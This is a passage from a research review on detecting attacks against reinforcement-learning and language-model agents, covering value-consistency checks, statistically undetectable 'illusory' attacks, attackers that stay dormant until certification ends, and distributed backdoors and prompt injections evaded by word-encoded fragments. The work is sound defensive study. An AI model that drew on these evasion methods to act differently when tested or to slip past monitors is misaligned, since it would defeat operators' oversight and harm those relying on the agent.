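The paper introduces a detector, ACTI, that compares how probable a transition is under two models, one that predicts forwards in time and one that predicts backwards. A version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

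The detectors that score transitions clearly did better than those that score single states, but part of ACTI's lead comes from averaging. On medium-strength faults, averaging over 20 steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. The two single-state detectors did not use averaging and might have improved with it too.

CUSUM probably did poorly because it summed the deviations of raw state readings from their clean averages, and a moving agent's readings drift away from those averages in normal operation. Clean TD errors would suit a running sum better because they average zero if the critic is accurate.

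None of the 15 detectors uses rewards or value estimates, so they cannot detect a change confined to the rewards. In one check, Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards and left the states and actions alone. The 15 detectors' scores did not move, while the AUROC of a CUSUM that used rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. But this CUSUM needed no critic, and an attack confined to the rewards would not harm a deployed agent that has stopped learning. A value check would be worth using only if it detected a harmful attack sooner or more reliably than a simple reward monitor.

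### Why AUROCs from different papers cannot be ranked

Intel's value check had a reported AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.827 for the Mahalanobis distance in the table above. These figures don't show that the value check is better, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects an AUROC.

The choice of clean cases can matter more than the choice of detector. In the lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free runs and labelled the last two-thirds of each as faulty. The detector whose scores rise towards the end of any run reached an AUROC of 0.81, even though there were no faults to detect. In a pilot for the newer comparison, accounting for the agent's actions seemed to add 0.09 to the AUROC when the clean steps came from earlier in the same run. The gain fell to 0.01 when the clean steps came from the same point in a matching run and the test covered ten policies per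 task instead of one.

The strength of the attack also has a large effect on detection. In the lander benchmark, the next-state predictor's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.93 as one fault, a change in how far the lander moves per step, grew stronger. Detection also varies by task. On the same four kinds of fault, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.645 in a task with a swinging two-part pendulum and 0.959 in one with a simulated humanoid.

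Detection delays are also hard to compare, because they depend on the threshold. The next-state predictor took 271.9 steps on average in the lander benchmark and 12.5 in the newer comparison. The faults and tasks differed, but so did the thresholds. The lander benchmark used the highest score on held-out clean data, while the newer comparison used a score that 5% of clean steps exceed. With the lander benchmark's stricter threshold, even the fault that the predictor detected fastest took 115 steps.

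Other studies report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common attacks are. Lin and colleagues attacked half of all steps. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of attacked steps and flags 5% of clean ones has a precision of 95%. If an attacker altered only 1% of steps, the same detector's precision would be 15%. AUROC does not depend on the share of attacked cases, so an operator can't work out from it how many alarms to expect or how many will be false.

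### Four kinds of detector side by side

The published scores don't support a ranking, so the table below compares how the detectors work and how they behaved in individual tests.

| | Per-input | Value | Next observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Clean observations, often also the policy network | A critic, clean TD errors and usually a live reward | Clean runs with varied actions, or the machine's equations | Clean action sequences, or observations from teammates |
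| **Earliest possible alarm** | At the first altered observation, before the agent acts | At the first altered observation if the previous reward has arrived; weak attacks take many steps | At the first altered observation, before the agent acts | After the first changed action; checks on action frequencies may need hundreds of steps |
| **Attacks caught** | Perturbations that leave a trace in a single observation | Forgeries that make the value estimate jump, and attacks that make true rewards fall short of predictions | Sudden jumps, overwritten commands and changed dynamics | Persistent attacks that disrupt the usual order of actions; teammates may also catch replays |
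| **Blind spots** | Replays, stale readings and slow drift | Forged rewards, forgeries that leave the value unchanged, and smooth changes in value | Slow drift, and replays after the first step | Replays if nobody else observes the agent, brief attacks and short episodes |
| **Running cost** | Under a microsecond for a distance between states; more for methods that run the policy again | One or two runs of the critic, plus the cost of measuring the reward | About 1 to 200 microseconds for short lists of readings; more for video frames | Almost nothing for counting actions; one network per teammate for predicting them |
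| **Response to harmless change** | May raise an alarm at unfamiliar scenery | Ignores changes irrelevant to the reward if the critic stays accurate | May raise an alarm at any change it cannot predict, such as a new payload | May raise an alarm after a policy update or in a situation that calls for unusual actions |

Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one detector over another. A drone that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each decision, and the next-state predictor typically needed 0.2 milliseconds. DEXTER is an exception, because it took up to 117 milliseconds in the task with the most readings. The main expense of a value check is more likely to be an extra sensor that measures the reward without relying on the signal under attack.

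In principle, a value check is most useful when inputs change in harmless ways. A drone that flies over snow for the first time receives unfamiliar images, but the snow doesn't affect how soon it will reach its goal. An accurate critic would give nearly the same estimates as before, so the TD errors would stay small, while an image-based per-input detector might raise repeated alarms. But the critic is also a neural network, and its estimates may become unreliable over snow too. Similar unreliability probably explains why DeepADMR's alarm score rose when Yahja and colleagues moved a working routing policy to a larger network.

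## Can an attacker who knows the detector avoid it?

An attacker can sometimes avoid every possible detector if they can forge everything the detector reads and predict how the environment would have responded. Carlini and Wagner got past ten per-input detectors, but a better design might have stopped them. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proved that no detector can catch some attacks on agents. These attacks did less harm than unrestricted ones in the paper's experiments, and they become detectable once the detector receives a relevant signal that the attacker can't forge.

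### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Most attacks on observations limit the size of each perturbation. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead limit how much the attack changes the statistics of whole trajectories, which here means the observations the agent receives and the actions it takes. Their attacker tries to

minimise the agent's expected return, subject to D(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε

P is the distribution of clean trajectories, Q is the distribution of attacked ones, and D is the KL divergence. Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* used the same measure for how well a secret message is hidden inside an innocent one. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) explains that the KL divergence determines how fast the best detector's error probability can fall as it gets more data. If ε is zero, clean and attacked trajectories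 have the same distribution. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack. Each forged observation in such an attack can differ from the true one by as much as the attacker likes.

In their simplest example, each episode lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The right action gives a reward of 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and a wrong action gives no reward. The agent takes the right action for whichever state it observes, so its expected return without an attack is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

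An unrestricted attacker swaps the two readings every time, so the agent is always wrong and its return is 0. But the agent now observes A in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, and a detector that only counted A readings over 30 episodes could distinguish the two rates about 97% of the time.

To stay perfectly hidden, the attacker has to keep the readings at 1/3 A and 2/3 B. It can still report B whenever the true state is A, which supplies half of the B readings it needs. To get the other half, it leaves the reading unchanged in a random half of the episodes where the true state is B, and reports A in the rest of those episodes.

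| True state | Reading the agent receives | Share of episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The expected return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and no hidden attack in this example can push it lower. B is the true state in two thirds of episodes and the reading in two thirds, so both must be B in at least a third of episodes. Staying hidden therefore reduces the damage the attacker can do by a sixth.

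The attack relies on the agent not knowing where it will start. If every run began in the same state and every action had a fixed effect, only the true observations would fit the agent's actions, so any false ones would be detectable. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack.

For longer runs, they list three things an agent can check: whether each observation is a possible state, whether it follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability, and whether earlier steps influence it when they shouldn't. Per-input detectors check the first, next-state predictors check the second, and detectors with a longer window can check the third. An attack that passes all three checks produces the same stream of observations as a clean run, even if the true states and rewards are completely different.

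### What a TD error can reveal

A TD error is a calculation on the trajectory. If the reward also comes from the agent's observations and actions, nothing else enters the calculation, and the data-processing inequality applies. For any calculation T,

D(T(P) ‖ T(Q)) ≤ D(P ‖ Q)

Processing data can discard evidence of an attack but can't add any. Under a perfect illusory attack the right-hand side is zero, so the TD errors have the same distribution with and without the attack, and neither a more accurate critic nor a longer running sum can help detect it. In the two-state example, an agent that reads A and takes the action for A computes a reward of 2, which is what its critic predicted, so the error is zero in every episode.

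If the divergence ε is small but not zero, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than √(ε/2), where ε is calculated with natural logarithms, according to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026). For example, if ε is 0.02, a detector that flags 5% of clean trajectories can catch at most 15% of attacked ones.

The divergence must be computed over everything the detector has read, so small amounts add up. Suppose the attacker in the example tried to do more damage by reporting A in 40% of episodes. The return would fall from 0.167 to 0.133, and the divergence would be only about 0.01 per episode. Over 100 episodes it would reach about 1, and the best detector's detection rate could then be about 50 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

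The inequality limits the best possible detector, and most real detectors fall well short of that limit. A value check could therefore detect an imperfect attack better than other detectors do, if the critic happens to concentrate the evidence the attack leaves.

With true rewards, however, a detector can catch the attack in two episodes out of three. The TD errors for the three rows of the table become −1/2, −2 and 0, and their average, −5/6, equals the change in return that the attack causes. The detector needs no critic in this example, because clean episodes never have a reward of zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no such signal, and add that true rewards are often too rare or too delayed to give much information about the current state.

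An independent sensor can do the same job if it measures the right quantity. Franzmeyer and colleagues let an attacker forge only some of the readings from a cart balancing a pole. An agent trained alongside an attacker earned an average return of 182 when it could trust the pole's angle and angular velocity, but only 16 when it could trust the cart's position and velocity. Agents without that training earned about 10 and 9 in the same two cases. The experiment measured control, not detection, but a trusted reading likewise helps a detector only if it depends on what the attacker is hiding.

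*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources. For six of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources, an attacker could change the prediction slightly with almost no effect on the detector. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding a check on acreage eliminated the remaining two.

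### Tests on simulated agents and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, holding a pendulum upright, and moving two bodies, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Their detector predicts each observation from the previous observation and action, and flags the whole episode if any prediction error exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 3% of clean episodes.

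The table compares three attacks on two of the tasks. The damage-only attack was trained to reduce the agent's reward within a limit on perturbation size. The learned illusory attack had the same limit but also had to keep its forgeries close to what the environment would have produced.

| Attack | HalfCheetah: episodes flagged | HalfCheetah: return | Hopper: episodes flagged | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
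| None | 3.1% | 2,594.6 | 3.4% | 958.1 |
| Damage-only | 97.1% | −1,643.8 | 95.6% | −761.5 |
| Learned illusory | 4.7% | −178.9 | 3.5% | −157.5 |
| Perfect illusory | 3.3% | 5.9 | 3.2% | 679.2 |

The detector caught nearly every damage-only attack but flagged illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes. Average damage across the four tasks, where 100% is the most damage in each task, was 87% for the damage-only attack, 67% for the learned illusory attack and 57% for the perfect one. In Hopper, the perfect attack lowered the return by only 29%. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the hopping motion hardly depends on what the agent observes.

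The result for the learned attack is weaker than it looks, because its training penalised the gap between each forged observation and the true prediction, which is almost the same gap the detector measures. A detector with a longer memory might have found traces that neither the training penalty nor this detector measured. The perfect attack would also defeat that detector, but it depends on the symmetrical starting positions in these tasks, which give the attacker a false start that is as likely as the true one.

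Robust training didn't make up for the lack of detection. When the agent trained alongside an attacker that aimed solely to do damage, the learned illusory attack's score fell only from 67% to 65%.

Ten people also watched short clips of the cart and the pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 34.2% of clean clips, 81.4% of clips with the damage-only attack and 32.4% of clips with the learned illusory attack. They clearly noticed the damage-only attack, but with roughly 100 judgements of each kind, the study can't rule out that people reject clips with the illusory attack about ten percentage points more often than clean ones. The cart clips were also only ten frames long, so the test is weak evidence about how well an operator who watches a machine all day would notice the attack.

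### What hiding requires

The attacker in these experiments could read the true state, replace every observation and simulate the environment exactly. Other work on stealthy attacks makes similar assumptions. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the machine's dynamics, its controller and the alarm threshold. By contrast, someone who forges a drone's satellite signal controls only one of several sensors and may know little about the wind or the drone's payload. Errors in the attacker's model leave evidence, and Rani and Franceschetti's information advantage condition relies on that evidence.

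An attacker without a model can still try to hide from particular detectors. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) considers this case and distinguishes detectors that use only the size of the residuals, such as a standard CUSUM, from those that also check their signs or their correlation over time. An attack that evades one type may not evade the other.

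Hiding takes little computation once an attacker has an accurate simulator. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the illusory attack for 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for the damage-only attack, and the perfect attack needed no training.

An attacker may need only a rough model if the detector has blind spots. Chebolu and colleagues studied a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where trained models predict the condition of parts such as the pump. Their detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, but for 64.7% of the combinations of prediction task and compromised channels, some harmful change had no effect on the detector to a first approximation. Attackers who planned with substitute models achieved between about 40% and 100% of the harm possible with full knowledge, while barely changing the detector's residuals. The predictions were separate, though,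 so the attacker never had to keep a forgery consistent from one step to the next.

### How much damage a hidden attacker can do

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker who overwrites the agent's actions but can't forge its observations. They argue that a limit on the size of the change doesn't make an attack hard to detect, because a small change can have an effect that would be very unlikely in normal operation. Their measure of detectability is

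I = average of D( next state under the altered action ‖ next state under the commanded action )

The average covers the states and actions that occur during the attack. CUSUM's detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to this divergence, I, so an attacker who cuts I to a third roughly triples the delay.

In a simulated warehouse that orders stock to meet uncertain demand, one attack kept each altered order close to the original, and another kept I low. The two did similar damage, but CUSUM took about three times as long to detect the one with low I. A defender can use the same mathematics. For a system with a known model and few states, a linear program finds the least detectable attack that causes a given loss, so an engineer can compare policies by how detectable that attack would be under each.

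In their setting, an attack with I equal to zero is harmless because the states the agent visits follow the same probabilities as they would without the attack, and the reward depends only on those states and the commanded actions. When the attacker forges observations, harm no longer has to produce evidence, which is why a perfect illusory attack can do serious damage.

When the link between damage and detectability holds, an attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer must do less damage per step. Suppose an attack shifts the average of some monitored signal by θ standard deviations at every step and reduces the agent's reward by a proportional amount. The divergence is about θ²/2 per step, or nθ²/2 over n steps. To keep the total below ε, the attacker must keep θ below √(2ε/n), so the total damage grows only as √n. With ε = 0.5, the largest shift is 0.1 standard deviations over 100 steps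 and 0.01 over 10,000, so an attack that lasts 100 times as long does only ten times the damage.

An attacker who doesn't mind eventually being caught can do more total damage with a slow attack than a fast one if nothing else limits how long the attack runs. Halving θ halves the damage per step but makes detection take about four times as long, so the total damage before the alarm roughly doubles.

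For control systems with random noise, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) derives a limit on how much an attack with a given detectability can worsen the operator's estimate of the machine's state. The limit depends on the machine, the noise and what the attacker knows. The evidence from trained agents is more mixed. Kazari's worst-case attacks had to do less damage to avoid detection in only three of four games. Chebolu and colleagues found the same trade-off on their hydraulic rig, where the attack that most often gave false reassurance about a failing part set off the alarm at least 94.8% of the time. Attacks planned around the detector caused fewer such errors and set off the alarm about half the time.

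### An attacker who waits for the test to end

Many systems undergo tests before deployment and much less scrutiny afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed. During the test, the data have exactly the same distribution as data from a clean system, so no test can detect the attacker. If the system then runs for H episodes without inspection, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

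H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here v is the rate of harmful events under attack, p is the normal rate, and 1 − γ is the lowest acceptable probability that a clean system passes. With H = 100, v = 0.9, p = 0.2 and 1 − γ = 0.95, this comes to about 67 extra events. A stricter test reduces this number only by failing more clean systems.

Singh tried the strategy on simulated robots whose plans come from language models. After certification, the planners commanded the robots to move too close together in 34 of 36 episodes, compared with 9 of 40 in calibration runs. In a separate test on software agents handling simulated bank accounts, attacked agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks after certification, while unattacked agents broke none in 191. The attacker doesn't need to be told when the test ends. A language model that received only noisy hints estimated the probability that certification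 had passed at 0.07 during the test and 0.74 afterwards, on average.

Monitoring during deployment removes the attacker's safe period, but a sequential test tuned to one attack rate has the same weakness as a CUSUM tuned to one size of shift. In one of Singh's robot tasks, the normal rate of harmful events is 22.5%. A monitor tuned to a rate of 88% accumulates evidence of an attack, on average, only when the actual rate exceeds about 58%. An attacker who stays just below 58% can more than double the normal rate and often go unnoticed for a long time.

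Singh's alternative considers many possible attack rates at once. After t tasks with K harmful events, it computes

M = average over rates q of (q/p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

where p₀ is the highest rate the operator accepts as normal, and the candidate rates q are spread evenly between p₀ and 1. The monitor shuts the system down permanently when M reaches 1/α. If the true rate never exceeds p₀, the probability of a false shutdown during the whole deployment is at most α.

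The harm is also limited whatever the attacker does, even if it can read M at every step. The number of events above the accepted rate grows at most about as fast as the square root of the deployment length, as in the calculation for θ. With p₀ = 20% and α = 5%, Singh's formula gives a limit of about 22 excess events in 100 tasks and about 258 in 10,000. In the robot example, the best possible attacker could cause on average about 14 excess events in 100 tasks against this monitor and 35 against the one tuned to 88%.

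In live tests on the banking agents, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current score. Without monitoring, the agents committed an average of 12.00 violations in 24 tasks. The monitor tuned to one rate reduced this to 4.71, and the mixed monitor to 3.81. Neither raised a false alarm in 48 clean deployments.

Part of the improvement came from stopping work. The mixed monitor shut down 45 of 48 attacked deployments, which completed 12.2 tasks on average. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.2 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so the attacker also seems to have held back.

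Singh's monitor counts harmful outcomes without using a critic, and assumes that the attacker can't alter the record of those outcomes. If the attacker couldn't alter the rewards either, a value check might raise the alarm earlier, when the agent enters a dangerous state but before any harm occurs. That would matter most for a drone, where the first harmful event may be a crash.

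## Does the comparison carry over to language-model agents?

Researchers have compared single-message and multi-step detectors on language-model agents. Reading earlier steps often helps detect an attack split over several messages, but adds little when each message contains an obvious clue. No published study appears to have tested a value-consistency check as an attack detector for these agents.

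### Steps and split instructions

At each step, the model in a language-model agent reads the text so far, then writes a message or calls a tool, such as a database query. The program running the agent adds the tool's result to the text before the next step. An observation can be a tool result, a document, or a message from the user or another agent. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) treats each turn as a step in a Markov decision process whose state is the whole history of observations and actions.

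A harmful instruction can reach the agent in several ways. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the instruction often arrives whole. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. In a distributed backdoor, compromised tools each return one fragment of a hidden program, so no single message contains all of it.

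The coin-flip argument applies here too. If each fragment looks like ordinary traffic, no detector that reads one fragment at a time can work. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested this with the trained detector from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The detector had an AUROC of 0.82–0.84 on simple fragments, but about 0.50 on fragments made to resemble normal tool results. Joining those fragments into one text did not help. A score for whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into one object reached 1.0.

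A monitor that reads everything may still miss attacks. In another test, Hu and Wang encoded the fragments as ordinary-looking words and set each monitor to flag 5% of benign cases. A monitor that read all the fragments blocked none of 50 attacks, and the AgentDojo detector blocked 10 when it read the full record. A monitor given the encoding method blocked all 50, but a real defender would rarely know that method.

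### A backdoor spread over several tools

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the earlier steps contribute. In its system, a manager agent divides each task among three sub-agents. The sub-agents query a database of employees, projects and salaries in one tool environment, and call weather, news and geography services in the other.

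Four poisoned tool results each carry an encrypted fragment of a program. The agents treat the fragments as noise and continue with the user's task. After the run, a component controlled by the attacker, which needs all four fragments, collects them from the agents' memory, then decrypts and runs the program.

The researchers used five models: Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (35 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They collected 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps. No fragment appeared in 1,101 of them. The attack succeeded in 428 of the other 981, and its success rate ranged from 14.5% for Qwen2.5 to 72.1% for Gemma 4.

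The main comparison is between two trained classifiers. The per-observation detector scores the latest tool result using three statistics: how random its characters look, the share of them that could belong to encoded data, and the share outside the basic English character set. The other computes 22 statistics over the run so far. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the runs without fragments. On held-out runs, the false-alarm rates were 1.0–1.7%.

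Encrypted text is easy to distinguish from normal tool output, so the researchers made a second version of the recorded runs, in which ordinary English words encode the same fragments, and retrained the detectors on it. They also tested each detector with and without the length of the observations. The table shows the share of the 428 successful attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | Length | Encrypted fragments | Fragments encoded as words |
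|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | Available | 100% | 77.8% |
| Run so far | Available | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Latest observation | Withheld | 93.7% | 30.4% |
| Run so far | Withheld | 99.5% | 44.4% |

The length control matters because the word-encoded fragments made tool results about a third longer than clean ones. A detector could catch many attacks just by flagging long results, without using any history. Combining several steps may weaken this clue by mixing long results with normal ones. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that averaging over all the steps in a run similarly hid the abnormal ones.

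The difference in length also depends on how the researchers happened to build the attack, and an attacker could offset it by shortening the tool's genuine output. Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only length had an AUROC of 0.940 on R-Judge, a collection of agent transcripts for testing safety monitors. The classifier's performance fell to chance when the attacks matched the benign transcripts in length.

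Without length as an input, the detector that read the run so far did better than the per-observation detector, but its access to history may not fully explain the advantage, because it also used 22 statistics instead of three. The advantage also depended on the tools. It appeared for all five models in the database environment, but the per-observation detector did better for four of the five in the other environment. The researchers did not make the texts equally long, so other statistics may still have reflected length.

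Against encrypted fragments, the detector that read each run up to the current step usually raised its alarm at the first step, leaving a median of 12 steps to stop the run. It flagged 1.1% of runs without fragments, but 27.6% of all runs the researchers labelled safe. That label includes 553 runs in which fragments arrived but the attack failed. The figures imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those runs, and an operator would probably want those alarms.

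AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent transcripts, failed to distinguish attacks from safe runs. It flagged 93% of successful attacks but also about 91% of safe runs. The agents' reasoning was normal throughout, so their behaviour gave it little to detect.

The trained detectors did not transfer well to unfamiliar tools. A classifier trained on encrypted fragments in the weather, news and geography environment still had an AUROC of 0.864 on the database runs, but at its original threshold it caught no attacks. A defender would need to recalibrate the threshold for each new set of tools.

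### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A language model can also act as the monitor by judging what the messages mean. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 transcripts covering decomposition attacks and prompt injections. The monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 10, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

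| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: attacks caught | Injection: AUROC | Injection: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

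Reading the whole conversation helped against both attacks when the monitor judged the agent's action. When it judged intent, the monitor was almost useless against injections, and even at its strictest threshold it flagged 63% of benign transcripts. The benign transcripts in that test contained the same injected instruction, but the agent ignored it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself can't distinguish them from successful attacks. Its alarms on these transcripts are false only if the operator wants to detect successful attacks and not attempts.

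The single-message monitor's 78.4% also shows that many decomposition attacks included at least one suspicious action, so they were less completely split up than Hu and Wang's hardest cases. Gemma 4 both wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and monitored them, which could have made the monitoring easier, but Pramod and colleagues also tested other models as monitors.

Monitors that caught the attacks often raised the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the attacker's goal. Against decomposition attacks, the whole-conversation monitor that judged actions raised a timely first alarm in 43% of cases, and the one that judged intent did so in 17%. Most of the other first alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm.

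*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of two defences for a chat model rather than a tool-using agent. One defence checked prompts and answers separately, while the other read each answer together with its prompt. The researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Human testers trying to obtain dangerous weapons information found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the first defence and two in 226,000 against the second, about half the rate. If the defences were equally strong and the discoveries independent, a result at least this favourable to the second would occur about a quarter of the time.

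An attacker can also split a task across several accounts, so that no single conversation contains all of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for cybersecurity tasks. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all the attacks split within a conversation, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

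Their alternative groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends a group to a language model once enough weak signs of an attack accumulate. It caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier in simulated traffic and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

### What could serve as a value estimate?

The closest equivalent of a value estimate is a forecast of whether the agent will complete its task. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines the value of an action as the expected probability of future success after taking it. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 at the end, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 1. Before the end of the run, the TD error is then just the change in the forecast:

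δ = V(next history) − V(current history)

These changes vary on clean runs even if the forecast is accurate. If the first forecast is p, the expected squares of the changes add up to p(1 − p) over a complete run, including the final change to 1 or 0. For p = 0.6 and 14 steps, the total is 0.24, so a typical step changes the forecast by about 0.13. An attack that lowers the forecast by 0.05 at one step would be hard to notice.

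Adding up the errors helps less here than when an agent receives regular rewards, because the sum of the changes is just the latest forecast minus the first. A running total that adds decreases, subtracts increases and never goes below zero equals the forecast's drop from its highest point so far. An attack that starts when the forecast is 0.6 can lower it by at most 0.6, however long the attack lasts.

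Current forecasts also capture a task's difficulty better than how well an attempt is going. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its chance of success at each step. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC for predicting success from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained forecast in two of the environments.

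In live tests on household tasks, training made the model better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not reliably better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A value check depends on distinguishing attempts, because subtracting one forecast from the next removes any part that reflects the task's fixed difficulty. In a text-based game environment, Hathidara found that the model improved at distinguishing attempts at the same task over the first three steps, but not over the full episode.

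*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a recurrent network to predict failure from the steps so far. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 56–93% of failures on average across four benchmarks. Sequential memory improved the ranking of risky steps on two benchmarks and worsened it on the other two. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) converts a series of step scores into a test that limits false alarms over a whole run. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold. Both methods predict failure whether or not there is an attacker.

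Two related papers use similar mathematics for purposes other than detecting attacks. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses TD errors to train a predictor of how difficult a question is for a model. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much two runs from the same state will disagree later.

When rewards are sparse, the check depends on its forecasts, which can be consistent without being accurate, as any critic's estimates can. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that enforcing consistency between a language model's successive beliefs did not always improve their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

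A forged tool result that reports success could also raise the critic's forecast. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a simpler check, which tests whether a result has a form that its tool can produce. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy episodes and caught 46% of injected corruptions, but detecting a plausible false value requires an outside reference.

Open-ended tasks often have no agreed definition of success, and an agent can complete a task without acting safely. In the distributed-backdoor runs, the agents could finish the user's task while collecting the hidden program. In about half of the successful injections in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. An accurate forecast of task success could stay high throughout these attacks, just as some forged observations leave a drone's value estimate unchanged.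 A critic could instead forecast the probability of a harmful outcome, but training it would require examples of harm that resemble future attacks.

Legitimate changes of plan can look like attacks. If an agent discovers that a file is missing, its chance of success may fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in one step, and a detector that flags large drops would raise an alarm. If the user changes the task, the old and new forecasts refer to different goals, so their difference is no longer a TD error. The check would have to confirm that the new request came from the user, then restart from it.
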